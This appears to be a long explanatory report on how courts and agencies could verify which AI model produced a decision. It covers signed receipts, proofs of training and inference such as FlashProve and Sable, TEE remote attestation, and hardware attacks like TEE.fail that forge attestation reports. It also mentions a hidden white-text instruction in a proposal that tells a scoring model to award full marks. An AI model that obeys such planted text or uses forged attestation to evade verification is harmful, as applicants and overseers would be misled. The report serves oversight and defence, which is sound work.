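Here *H* is a hash function, *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the hash of piece *i* together with its position, and the starting value *c*<sub>0</sub> comes from the request. If anyone removes, alters or reorders a piece, every later value changes. The service signs the final value, so the customer can also tell if the answer was cut short.

Requests often pass through other software before they reach the company. The agency's IT contractor might run a gateway that adds standard instructions to every claim. Under AEX, the contractor would sign a receipt for that change, linking what the agency sent to what the company received. The agency decides which middlemen it accepts.

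In the refused claim, the receipt would show that the company's key signed this refusal in reply to this file. The company could not later deny giving the answer, and the agency could not show a court an altered version of the file. This would help a forum divide responsibility between the company and the agency.

Guan says a receipt does not prove that the answer is true, that the company added no hidden prompt, or that the weights are the ones it advertises. If the signer is dishonest, the receipt proves only that the signer signed it. A company that secretly sent files with foreign addresses to a cheaper model could still issue a valid receipt for each one.

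Such a receipt still has legal value, because the signature covers the whole response, including the model name the company put in it. If the name is false, the company has signed a false statement. An investigator or whistleblower who found out which model really ran could use that statement as evidence against the company.

### Declaring and proving how a model was trained

Developers can sign statements about a model's history in the same way. CoSAI recommends signed provenance claims, in which a named party states that it produced a model by a certain process from certain inputs. The benefits company might sign a statement that it removed from its training data all past decisions in which caseworkers had counted nationality against people. If the statement proved false, software buyers could stop trusting the company and go elsewhere, but a claimant cannot choose another benefits agency.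 The assurance that signing gives also depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy and uncompromised (Google, 2025).

To prove a model's history, the developer would have to prove the training itself. Training consists of a long series of small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of data, measures how badly the model predicts it, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights:

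*θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *U*(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the weights after *t* steps, *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the batch of data, and *U* is the update rule in the training recipe. A zero-knowledge proof of training shows, without revealing the data or the weights, that the declared steps on committed data produce the final weights from the starting weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that such a proof does not usually hide the recipe, and that most early work covered very simple models.

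These proofs remain far too slow for large models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image classifier. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang review attempts to prove the training of language models. The most advanced, VeriLoRA, proves single steps of fine-tuning in which the developer adjusts a small set of added weights. Each step takes about 250 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights, so even a short run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also cite an estimate that proving the training of a leading model from scratch would take about 500,000 times as much work as the training itself.

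Rounding is a difficulty as well as speed. Zero-knowledge systems work in whole numbers, so earlier proofs cover a converted version of the calculation that leaves out the rounding AI chips do at every operation. This makes little difference for a single answer, but the differences add up over millions of training steps, which matters because the goal is to prove what the chips did.

The alternative is to repeat some of the training and compare the results, but rounding causes problems here too. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Chips that work in parallel add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so two runs of the same training can end with different weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a training method that always adds the numbers in the same order. Anyone can repeat any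 single step of the run on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same bits. To make this possible, the developers published all the data, every intermediate version of the weights, and the code.

Others have tried to reduce the computation that checking requires. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training with occasional demands to replay part of the training. They tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It can also check whether particular data was used in training and, more unusually, whether particular data was left out. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers the case where a customer pays someone else to fine-tune a model, for models of up to 14 billion weights. The auditor must see the weights and data for each part it replays, which is tolerable for a customer who owns the data but unattractive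 to a company that sells access to a secret model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for much larger models that would keep these things secret. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the recipe, the data and the starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device owned by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between the machines. Without that device, the developer could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place. The auditor then picks calculations at random, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that they were correct.

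Random checks reduce the work of verification but can miss small deviations. If 1 percent of the numbers in a result are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss them all is 0.99<sup>4605</sup>, or about 10<sup>−20</sup>. If only one number in 100,000 is wrong, the same checks miss it about 95 percent of the time. Small faults are normally harmless because training tolerates noise, but someone trying to plant a hidden weakness would try to keep the changes small.

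Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working prototype is about three years away and would add roughly 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. They have not built the full system, and they list thirteen open problems. The design does not cover reinforcement-learning post-training, the later stage in which developers reward a model for preferred answers, which shapes much of how the model treats people.

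The phrase "proof of training" can also mean something weaker. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses test texts, so it cannot prepare the model for those texts. The developer then proves how well the committed model scores on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. This is much faster than proving the training steps, which the system ignores, so the proof gives no evidence about whether the company used the old caseworkers' decisions.

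### A vote on how a model should be trained

The gap matters most where the public is supposed to decide how a model is made. Anthropic trains its models partly with a written constitution, a list of principles that an AI system uses to judge the model's answers. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 people proposed and voted on principles online, and the researchers reduced the results to 75 principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that these overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own list and emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on them performed as well as the original and showed less bias.

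No major company has handed decisions about its AI models to the public. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how blockchain methods and AI might help each other, attribute this to the difficulty of combining people's views and companies' weak incentives to share control. They also describe an enforcement problem. Some online communities vote on changes to software that runs on a blockchain, a ledger maintained jointly by many computers, and the result can change the code automatically. A vote about an AI model has no such effect, because a company trains the model on its own machines. Developers could put down a deposit and lose it if they failed to prove that they had trained the model as the community decided, but Allen and colleagues argue that such decisions cannot be enforced effectively without workable proofs of training.

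Even a perfect proof would enforce only part of the decision. Somebody chooses the participants, merges their suggestions into 75 sentences and decides how those sentences enter the training. A proof could show that the company used the agreed text in the agreed way, but not that the text fairly represented what people wanted or that the finished model follows the principles. If the organisers gave more votes to people with more money, as many blockchain communities do, the proof would enforce that result just as strictly.

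How far a vote could be enforced also depends on what people vote on. Principles such as "treat people impartially" take effect mostly in post-training, which the most ambitious proof design leaves out. A vote to keep certain data out of training is easier to check. If claimants voted to exclude past benefit decisions, an exclusion query like Liu and Sharma's could test whether the company had obeyed. But the query would have to identify the forbidden data, and a summary of the old decisions written by another model might carry the same bias into training unnoticed.

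For now, a community would get the strongest evidence by fine-tuning a published model on data its members had chosen. Allen and colleagues suggest that communities could govern their own variants of shared models this way. The members would have no trade secret to protect, so they could publish the data and the intermediate weights and let anyone replay the steps. But their model would be smaller and probably weaker than those the leading companies sell, and most of its training would have happened before they had a vote.

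## Trusted hardware that reports what software is running

The benefits company can sign its weights and its answers, but the agency still has to trust the company's claim about which model its servers load. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated region of the processor, can replace part of that claim with evidence from the machine. The processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software that loads into the region, and signs it with a key that the machine's owner should not be able to reach. Anyone with the right certificates can then check the signed measurement remotely, a process called remote attestation.

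### One attestation, step by step

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines common terms for this process. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, but this document is informational, not a standard. It separates three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, here the company's server. The verifier appraises the evidence. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision, here the agency deciding whether to send a claim file. One organisation can hold several roles, so the agency's own software could do the verifying.

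1. The agency's software sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The server's processor retrieves the measurement it took when the TEE started, which covers the code and settings that loaded.
3. The processor puts the measurement, the nonce and a public key belonging to the TEE into a report, and signs the report with its attestation key.
4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from that signature back to the company that made the processor. The maker's certificate vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
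5. The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash that the approved software would produce.
6. The agency's software checks that its encrypted connection ends at the public key in the report. Only then does it send the claim file.

The nonce stops the company from sending a report it saved last month, before it changed the software. The check on the connection stops it from running the approved software on one machine, passing on that machine's genuine report, and processing the claims on another. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a relay for requests to AI models with these checks built in. The agency's IT contractor might run this kind of gateway. The customer's software holds back each request until the relay has passed the checks, so a failed check delays the request but exposes none of it. The relay adds about six milliseconds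 to each request.

A nonce shows that the processor signed the report after the agency asked for it, but the measurement in the report may be older. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may collect values when it starts and sign them much later. If the company's server started in March, a report signed in September still contains the March measurement and omits any later change in memory that did not pass through a measured step.

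Courts will also care who keeps the evidence. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier and shows the agency only the result. In the background-check model, the server gives the evidence to the agency, which forwards it to a verifier. An agency that may have to defend a refusal two years later should prefer the background-check model, because it can keep the evidence for a court's expert to assess again.

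### Tying the measurement to readable source code

The comparison in step 5 is only as informative as the reference value. A measurement is a string of characters that doesn't show what the program does, so attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues write. If the company supplies the reference value, a match shows only that the company is running the program it intended to run. That program could contain a line that counts foreign passports against people.

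For the hash to mean more, someone independent has to read the source code, and someone has to show that the running program was compiled from it. Showing this is difficult because compiling the same source twice usually gives slightly different files, and so different hashes. The compiler may record the time, copy in folder names or process the parts in a different order. A reproducible build removes these variations, so anyone who follows the published build instructions gets an identical file and the same hash. An auditor who has read the source can then recognise the program from its hash.

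Xie and colleagues call their version of this procedure "Audit, Reproduce, Pin, Attest". The customer, or a coding agent working for the customer, reads the source, rebuilds it, stores the resulting hash in the software that makes the requests, and checks every server against it. They kept the part that handles customers' text to 851 lines. To test whether an audit would find faults, they planted ten and had two ordinary coding agents look for them. One found eight and the other all ten. The software that serves a large language model is far longer than 851 lines, and the researchers chose the faults themselves, so an audit of the benefits company's system would probably miss more.

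The large cloud services fall short of this standard, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. When the post appeared, Google signed and published the firmware that starts its protected machines but not the source code, so customers could confirm that they had Google's file but could not read what it did. Microsoft had published the source of the layer that runs underneath its customers' protected machines, but outsiders could not show that the running copy came from that source. Some of the startup data on Google's machines also had no signed reference values, so the firmware could match even if that data had changed.

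Weights have no source code in this sense, and nobody can tell from billions of numbers whether a model penalises foreign bank accounts. The closest equivalent to rebuilding software from source is repeating the training. Anyone can do this with OPEN-1B, but not with the benefits company's model, because the company will not publish its training data.

### What the measurement has to cover

A measurement of the serving code alone would say little about a language model, because so much of its behaviour depends on files that the code reads. Camargo suggested in August 2026 that the hardware should sign a statement covering several parts together:

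*R* = Sign<sub>*K*</sub>(*H*(*θ*), *H*(*I*), *H*(*S*), *H*(*C*), *t*)

Here *H* is a hash function, *θ* is the weights, and *I* is the inference policy, meaning any rules that steer or filter the model's words as it writes. *S* is the sampling configuration, *C* is the serving code, *t* is the time, and *K* is the signing key. An auditor who holds two such statements can tell which part changed between them without seeing the contents of any part.

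| Part left out | What the company could do unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Weights | Swap the model that the agency tested for a cheaper one |
| Steering rules | Make "refuse" likelier for some claims while the tested weights stay in place |
| Sampling rule | Let more chance into each answer, so that borderline claims come out differently on different days |
| Serving code | Load the approved files, then ignore them and apply others |
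| Time | Present a statement from before a change as proof about a decision made after it |
| System prompt | Add an instruction about foreign documents |
| Reference material | Give the model an outdated handbook to consult |

Camargo's signed statement omits the system prompt and the reference material. These appear in a separate manifest that would accompany the deployed system, but the manifest omits the serving code and the time. The agency's contract should require everything in both the statement and the manifest. For anything as short as a one-line system prompt, it should require a commitment rather than a bare hash, because a rival could guess the text and check the guess against the hash.

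The processor measures what loads when the TEE starts, which may not include the weights. Birkholz and colleagues describe how a chain of measurements can cover what loads later. Code that nobody can alter measures the next program before starting it, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure the application. For a language model, the serving code must also hash the weights and report the result. If any program in the chain fails to measure the next one, the report doesn't cover anything that loads afterwards.

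A rule's hash also does not cover the data that the rule looks up. If a steering rule takes its list of "high-risk" countries from another server, the company can edit the list every week without changing the rule's hash. Camargo describes steering whose strength depends on a profile of the user. The rule would be the same for everyone, as procedural regularity requires, but nobody could tell why two similar claimants got different answers unless the profile were recorded as an input.

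Camargo's statement identifies a configuration at a moment in time but is not tied to any particular answer. The signed receipts in Guan's proposal link an answer to a request but omit the configuration that produced it. A claimant disputing a refusal needs a single record of the request, the answer and the configuration.

### A grant agency with a secret scoring guide

Kemal Bicakci combines them in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026). A public agency uses a language model to help score research proposals. It wants to keep the model and the scoring guide secret, since applicants who knew them could write for the model instead of doing better science. Applicants want evidence that the agency used its approved model and guide on the proposal they actually sent.

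Before the model sees a proposal, ordinary software outside the TEE hashes the file as the applicant submitted it. The software then removes anything a human reader would not see, such as comments, hidden layers and invisible characters, and hashes the cleaned text. Bicakci includes the step of removing hidden content because an applicant could hide an instruction in the file, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling the model to award full marks. The software reports anything suspicious so that an auditor can see what it removed.

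The cleaned text then enters the TEE, where the model receives it along with its instructions and the scoring guide, and produces scores and reasons. Before anything leaves, the TEE signs a bundle with a key that it created for that session. The bundle contains:

- hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the complete input to the model, and the output
- the measurement and the processor's attestation report
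- the time, from an outside timestamping service
- the output itself

The bundle goes into a log that exposes any later deletion or change. A panel of people makes the funding decision and records where it disagreed with the model.

An auditor checks the measurement against a reference manifest, a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring guide, instructions and software. The agency signs and publishes the manifest when it adopts the policy, so the agency can't change what counts as approved after a complaint arrives. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency also maintains the manifest, and would prefer that a regulator, a standards body or a consortium hold it.

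With the same design, the refused claimant could hash their own copy of the file and compare it with the first hash in the bundle. A court's expert with access to the secret parts could rebuild the complete input and hash that too. If the system had fetched the claimant's citizenship from the residence register and added it to the input, the hash of a reconstruction without it would not match. The expert could therefore determine whether nationality reached the model, which neither the refusal letter nor a signed receipt could show.

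The cleaning step is a weak point because it happens outside the TEE, where no measurement covers it. If the software drops a comment in which the claimant explained the foreign bank account, the hashes of the original and cleaned versions will differ, but this doesn't reveal the omission because they differ for every file that needed cleaning. The auditor has to rerun the cleaning program on the original, compare the result, and judge whether the program should have dropped the comment. Moving the program into the TEE would bring it under the measurement but add to the code that must be audited.

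The attested record also ends with the model's output. If the model outputs "grant" and a caseworker refuses anyway, the only record of the refusal is whatever the agency writes down.

Bicakci lists five things that attestation does not guarantee:

- The approved model may be badly calibrated, biased or unsound, and attestation would show only that the agency used it consistently.
- The scoring guide may contain flawed criteria or favour a certain style of writing.
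- The training data may have given the model prejudices about institutions, languages or groups of people.
- The hardware may be compromised, since everything depends on the maker's keys and on firmware without hidden flaws.
- The cleaning software may miss new ways of hiding instructions in a document.

Better engineering could reduce the problems with hardware and cleaning. The other problems would remain even if the hardware were perfect, and they are closer to the claimant's complaint. Still, the bundle would narrow the dispute. The agency could no longer blame the refusal on a wrong version or a corrupted file, so it would have to defend the model and the instructions it chose.

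### Weights that stay locked until the machine passes

So far the company has run the model on its own or rented servers. A government may prefer to run the model on machines it controls, for instance to keep claim files inside the country. The company will worry that the agency, or somebody working there, will copy the weights.

In September 2026 the protected-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this situation called the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how it works. The company supplying the weights encrypts them and signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet. When the agency's machine starts, the protected program asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The processor, and the AI chip where the conditions require it, produce a report that ties together the challenge, the program's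 measurement and an encryption key for the reply. The broker checks the report's certificates, signatures and freshness, and whether anyone has revoked the machine's credentials. If every check passes, it releases the decryption key to that program alone.

Ordinary attestation produces a report that somebody has to read and act on. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, a system running the wrong software cannot read its own weights, so it cannot decide any claims. The company can also withdraw access later if the conditions change.

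The company is now the relying party, and the agency's machine is the attester. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE says the standard "protects the model from the customer". The public might still benefit, because the machines would sit in a government building where a court could send an inspector, and the agency could give auditors the same reports it gives the broker. But the company would write the conditions and could stop the agency's system by withdrawing the key. If it withdrew the key after a contract dispute, the agency might be unable to rerun an old claim for a court. A parliament that cared about appeals would want the contract to guarantee access for as long as a claimant can sue.

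The standard is at an early stage. OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. Its 91 public checks use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the AI chip. Passing them shows that the program follows its own rules, but the actual hardware needs a separate test. The broker also cannot distinguish a genuine signing key from one an attacker has extracted from a chip.

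### Fitting a large model into protected memory

The largest models do not fit on one chip. At two bytes a weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so the weights alone need more than ten chips, and the calculations for each word pass from chip to chip. Every chip has to run in its protected mode and produce its own evidence. The traffic between chips also needs protection, or the machine's owner could read or alter it.

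Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for large network routers, which they call a composite device. One component collects evidence from the others, adds a description of how they fit together, and sends everything to the verifier. The approach carries over to a rack of AI chips, but the verifier must then trust more than one manufacturer, typically Intel or AMD for the main processor and NVIDIA for the AI chips. It must also reject the evidence if any chip is missing or unprotected.

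Protection also slows the work. Bicakci advises agencies to measure the slowdown on their own systems and gives no single figure, because it depends on document length, memory use and traffic between components. A benefits agency that can wait a few seconds for each decision would notice the slowdown less than a company serving millions of conversations.

### Forged reports from cheap equipment

In September and October 2025, university researchers published three attacks on the TEEs that most of these designs rely on. All three need physical access to the server.

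Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented WireTap, an attack that extracted the key used to sign attestation reports on older Intel servers. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the second-hand parts cost under $1,000. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham presented Battering RAM, which cost about $50 and worked against both Intel and AMD systems with an older type of memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). The WireTap group then extended its work to current servers with TEE.fail, again for less than $1,000. According to the Ritual employee's post, one of the forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's check at the highest level of trust.

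SecurityWeek reported that the keys stolen in the TEE.fail attack also let an attacker defeat the protected mode on NVIDIA's AI chips, so that AI work runs unprotected while the attestation still passes. If the benefits company did this, it could show the agency valid attestation for the approved model and serve a different one.

Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it had never promised that its memory encryption would resist an attacker with physical access, and that it would not enter the problem in the public catalogue of security flaws. It took the same position on the later *TEE.fail* (2025) attack. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail, and it had given a similar answer to another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory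 Aliasing*.

Some partial remedies exist. Intel says that a stricter memory mode on its newer server processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail affects those processors. In December 2025 AMD issued firmware updates for a different flaw that also required physical access, although *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that flaw too as outside the scope of AMD's protections. AMD also lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the features of its EPYC 9006 generation. An agency buying these servers would need to establish whether the mitigations stop attacks like TEE.fail, and machines already in data centres will not gain them. Sakurai (2026) judged in *TEE Anchor* in September that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic.

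### Who has the machine

While the hardware remains vulnerable to physical attack, an attestation can be trusted only if the machine is kept somewhere secure. The benefits company's own data centre is a poor choice, because the company has both access to the machine and a reason to cheat. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a design for auditing secret software (not the similarly named proposal for safety tests), recommends that a neutral third party host the machines. Large cloud providers are the obvious candidates, because their buildings are hard to enter and a provider caught attacking its own customers would lose far more than it gained.

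However, an ordinary attestation report does not reveal where the machine is. The company could rent a few cloud servers for show and run the real service on a machine in its own office. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second signed statement, from a security chip that identifies the host as part of a cloud provider's platform.

Sakurai's method needs no extra chip. Every processor of the relevant types has a unique identifier. The data centre's operator checks this identifier against the maker's certificates, then signs its own certificate for it. After the usual attestation, the verifier compares the identifier in the report with the one in the operator's certificate, which took about five milliseconds in tests. The check still works if an attacker has stolen a key from a machine at home, because the maker's certificate ties that key to a processor the operator never certified.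 Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD offers cloud providers a special signing key.

These schemes only help if the agency has reason to trust the signer. If the benefits company certified every chip in its own data centre, the agency would be no better off. Sakurai also does not cover attackers who can access the organisation's own machines, including anyone who tampered with them before delivery.

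A neutral building does not protect against the host, either. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a flaw in AMD's design that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports without physical access to the machine. The researchers traced it to startup software that the cloud provider controls and that AMD's security model treats as untrusted. An agency using such a host would have had to trust it to be honest, much as it would without a TEE.

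### The chip maker's key

Every certificate chain in these designs ends with a chip maker, so the maker is the root of trust. Birkholz and colleagues point out that keys have to get into the chips, often in a factory, and that protecting them there requires more keys, which also need protection. In practice, the sequence ends with physical measures, such as a secure area inside the chip or a locked building that few people may enter.

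Sakurai notes that the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. The maker could therefore sign a convincing report for software that never ran. There is no evidence that Intel or AMD has done this, and doing so would put either company's business at risk. The Ritual employee writes that a government could order a maker to hand over keys, but calls this speculative. Whether a parliament should let private companies have the power to forge reports is as much a political question as a technical one.

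Bicakci suggests using hardware from several makers for important decisions. The agency could send each claim to an Intel machine and an AMD machine, run by different hosts, and investigate whenever the answers differed. A correct answer from either machine would expose a false answer from the other. Both would need the same random seed and the same order of arithmetic, or harmless rounding differences could trigger an investigation. The Ritual employee warns that each added machine increases the privacy risk, because every host that can check a claim also holds a copy of it and could leak the claimant's income, rent and medical history.

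## Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer

An agency that uses protected machines still has to trust the chip maker, however carefully it sets them up. A proof of inference (running a trained model) removes that need. The company commits to its weights once, then attaches to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that those weights, applied to the given text, produce it. Kroll and colleagues proposed the same steps for an agency's secret rule. Anyone who has the commitment, the text and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

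Here the rule contains billions of learned numbers, and the difficulty is producing the proof in a reasonable time. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites a system from 2024 that needed about an hour on 128 virtual processors to prove one run of GPT-2, a model with 81 million weights. In November 2026 Anthropic reported proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with nearly 5,000 times as many weights, at about 110 tokens a second on one chip. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

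### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of the work in running a language model is matrix multiplication, in which the computer combines a table of weights with a table of numbers that represent the text. vaamx's *gkr sumcheck practitioner guide*, an engineer's blog, puts the share at roughly 90 percent. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, so a proof that listed each one would be enormous.

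Someone who only wants to check the result can do far less work. Suppose the company multiplies *A* = (1 2 / 3 4) by *B* = (5 6 / 7 8), where the slash starts a new row, and claims the product is *C* = (19 22 / 43 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, then multiplies the first entry in each row of *B* by 1 and the second by 10 and adds the results, which gives 65 and 87. Doing the same to the rows of *A*, with 65 and 87 as the multipliers, gives 239 and 543. Doing it to *C* with the original 1 and 10 also gives 239 and 543, so *C* is probably right. If the company had written 51 in place of 50, the last figure would have been 553 instead of 543.

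In symbols, the checker confirms that

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

where *r* is the column of random numbers. For tables of size *n* this takes about 3*n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications, while redoing the work takes *n*<sup>3</sup>. At *n* = 4,096 the check is about 1,400 times cheaper.

The company must fix *C* before it learns *r*. If it had known the random numbers would be 1 and 10, it could have replaced 43 and 50 with 53 and 49, which also combine to 543. Real systems draw the numbers from a range so large that the company has no realistic chance of guessing them. These systems also compute the numbers from a hash of the company's commitments, so the company cannot know them until it has committed.

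A customer who has the weights but not the chips to run them can use such a check directly. *Maverick* (2026; not Meta's model of the same name) sends the matrix multiplications to a server and checks the results on the customer's machine. The server does no extra work, and the customer's machine needs at most about 7 GB of memory.

The refused claimant has no copy of the weights, so the proof has to work without one. A procedure called sumcheck reduces a claim about the whole product of a layer's weights and inputs to a claim about one random mixture of the weights and one random mixture of the inputs. For a table of 4,096 rows, this takes about 12 rounds. Using its commitment, the company can prove the value of the weight mixture without revealing the weights. Each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the company next proves the claim about the input mixture, working backwards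 layer by layer from the answer to the claimant's text.

Exponentials and rounding are harder to simplify, so for these steps the company usually proves that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 700 billion of these lookups for a model with 32 billion weights reading 16,384 tokens. Checking the proof takes little computation, but the company still has to run the model and then do much more work to build the proof.

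### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released the code in early November 2026. They tested it on a version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a model made of many sub-networks that uses only a few of them for each token. About 17 billion of its 400 billion weights are active at a time. FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models.

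Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements for the prover, which ran on one H100 chip at about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The company spends about 39 minutes preparing the commitment before the first proof.

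According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds when it works in batches. Anthropic found that FlashProve still uses 70 to 95 times the chip time that vLLM, a common program for serving models, needs to read the same texts. Protected hardware slows a server by 3 to 15 percent, according to figures Song cites.

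The team wrote proofs of the system's security in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. These proofs cover a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier that people would use has given the same results on every test, but nobody has proved it correct. Someone also has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they describe the same system as the paper and the running code.

*AViD Workshop 2026* quotes an earlier public commitment by Anthropic to build a prototype for tying a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. But it has no current plans to use FlashProve in its own products, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model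 Is Actually Answering You* that the code repository describes the software as an unmaintained research artifact.

### Ten thousand claims a day

Suppose the benefits company adopted FlashProve anyway, and the agency sent it 10,000 requests a day of 1,024 tokens each. At 110 tokens a second, proofs for those 10.24 million tokens would take about 93,000 seconds, or 26 hours, on one H100, so the company would need slightly more than one chip running continuously. The proofs would take up 188 GB a day, or about 69 TB a year.

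Solberg prices a proof that takes 92.5 seconds at 6.4 cents, which implies about $2.50 for an hour of chip time. At that rate, the day's proofs would cost only about $65. Checking them all would take 58 hours on a single processor thread, but a machine with enough memory to check 24 at once could finish in two and a half hours.

Solberg points out that FlashProve reaches its throughput figure with batches of 24 requests, and that the figure counts every token the model reads. By default, each proof checks only one token the model writes, the first after the 1,024-token prompt. *Maverick* quotes 58.8 seconds for proving a single next token after a prompt of that length, about six times the time per proof in a batch. If every proof took that long, the daily total would rise from 26 chip-hours to 163, but a benefits agency can usually wait for a batch to fill.

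The current system also cannot handle more than 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 English words. A claim file with a rental contract and three months of bank statements would not fit. Longer texts take more computation per token, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones.

Checking one token could be enough if the agency asked the model for its decision before its reasons, because that token would be "grant" or "refuse". Many models decide better when they reason first, though, and that reasoning then becomes part of the text before the checked token. The proof would show that the model produces "refuse" when given the claim file and that reasoning, but the company could have written the reasoning itself.

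FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token of a reply, and Ticong reports that it ran at the same speed. This mode accepts some tokens that the model did not rank first, so the agency would have to decide how far down the ranking a token may be. Passing the check does not establish how the text was produced.

A commitment can also support only a limited number of proofs. Song explains that with commitments of this type, each proof reveals a few masked pieces of the encoded weights, and after enough proofs an outsider could reconstruct them. Solberg puts FlashProve's limit at 688,127 batches. With 24 requests per batch, or about 16 million requests in total, the agency would take more than four years to reach that limit, but with one request per batch it would take 69 days.

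### The model in the proof and the model on the server

FlashProve proves that an answer came from a whole-number version of Llama 4 Maverick. Companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step, so an answer can change with the order of the additions, the chip and the other requests the server is handling. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so FlashProve replaces every operation with whole-number arithmetic and table lookups.

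The two versions usually choose the same next token. Solberg cites Anthropic's comparison with a 16-bit floating-point model on two sets of Wikipedia text, in which the first choices differed at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. Even at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout if each token differed independently. Models are probably more consistent on text they wrote themselves than on Wikipedia, so the real odds may be better. But when the researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point models with the whole-number model's first choices, none matched at every position.

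For the claimant this matters most in a borderline case, where the floating-point model on the server might refuse a claim that the whole-number model would grant. The company could not then prove the refusal, although it had done nothing wrong, and the agency could not tell it from a company that had swapped the model. Song adds that such failures leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on the secret calculation. Even if only one answer in a million failed, someone who sent about a million requests could begin to learn from the failures.

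### Serving the whole-number model

Sable, which Solberg built at the company MoonMath.ai, serves the same whole-number model that its proof covers. It defines an exact function for models of the Qwen family, including how each number rounds, how the model picks a token and when it stops. The proof covers every token of the reply. When the model picks tokens by chance, the function computes its random numbers from a value the customer supplies, so the company cannot keep drawing new ones until it gets the answer it wants.

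Solberg designed the function so that proving it would take little computation. Matrix multiplications take 8-bit inputs, the scaling factors are powers of two, and tables replace the exponentials. The sums also have to stay small, because proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, in Sable's case after about two billion values. If a sum could exceed that limit, the company could replace it with a different number that wraps to the same value, so Solberg proves that no sum can get that large.

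These choices reduce accuracy somewhat. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights picks the same token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 percent of positions. The loss is smaller on complete tasks, where two newer Qwen models stayed within 1.6 points of the originals on a broad test of knowledge and within 1.7 on school mathematics. Careful design can also recover accuracy without adding work to the proof. Solberg removed 53 percent of one model's loss on a standard measure of text prediction by adjusting how the attention step divides its scaling.

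An agency could avoid the mismatch by treating the whole-number model as the official one. It would test that version, approve it and publish the commitment to it, and the accuracy of the floating-point original would no longer matter.

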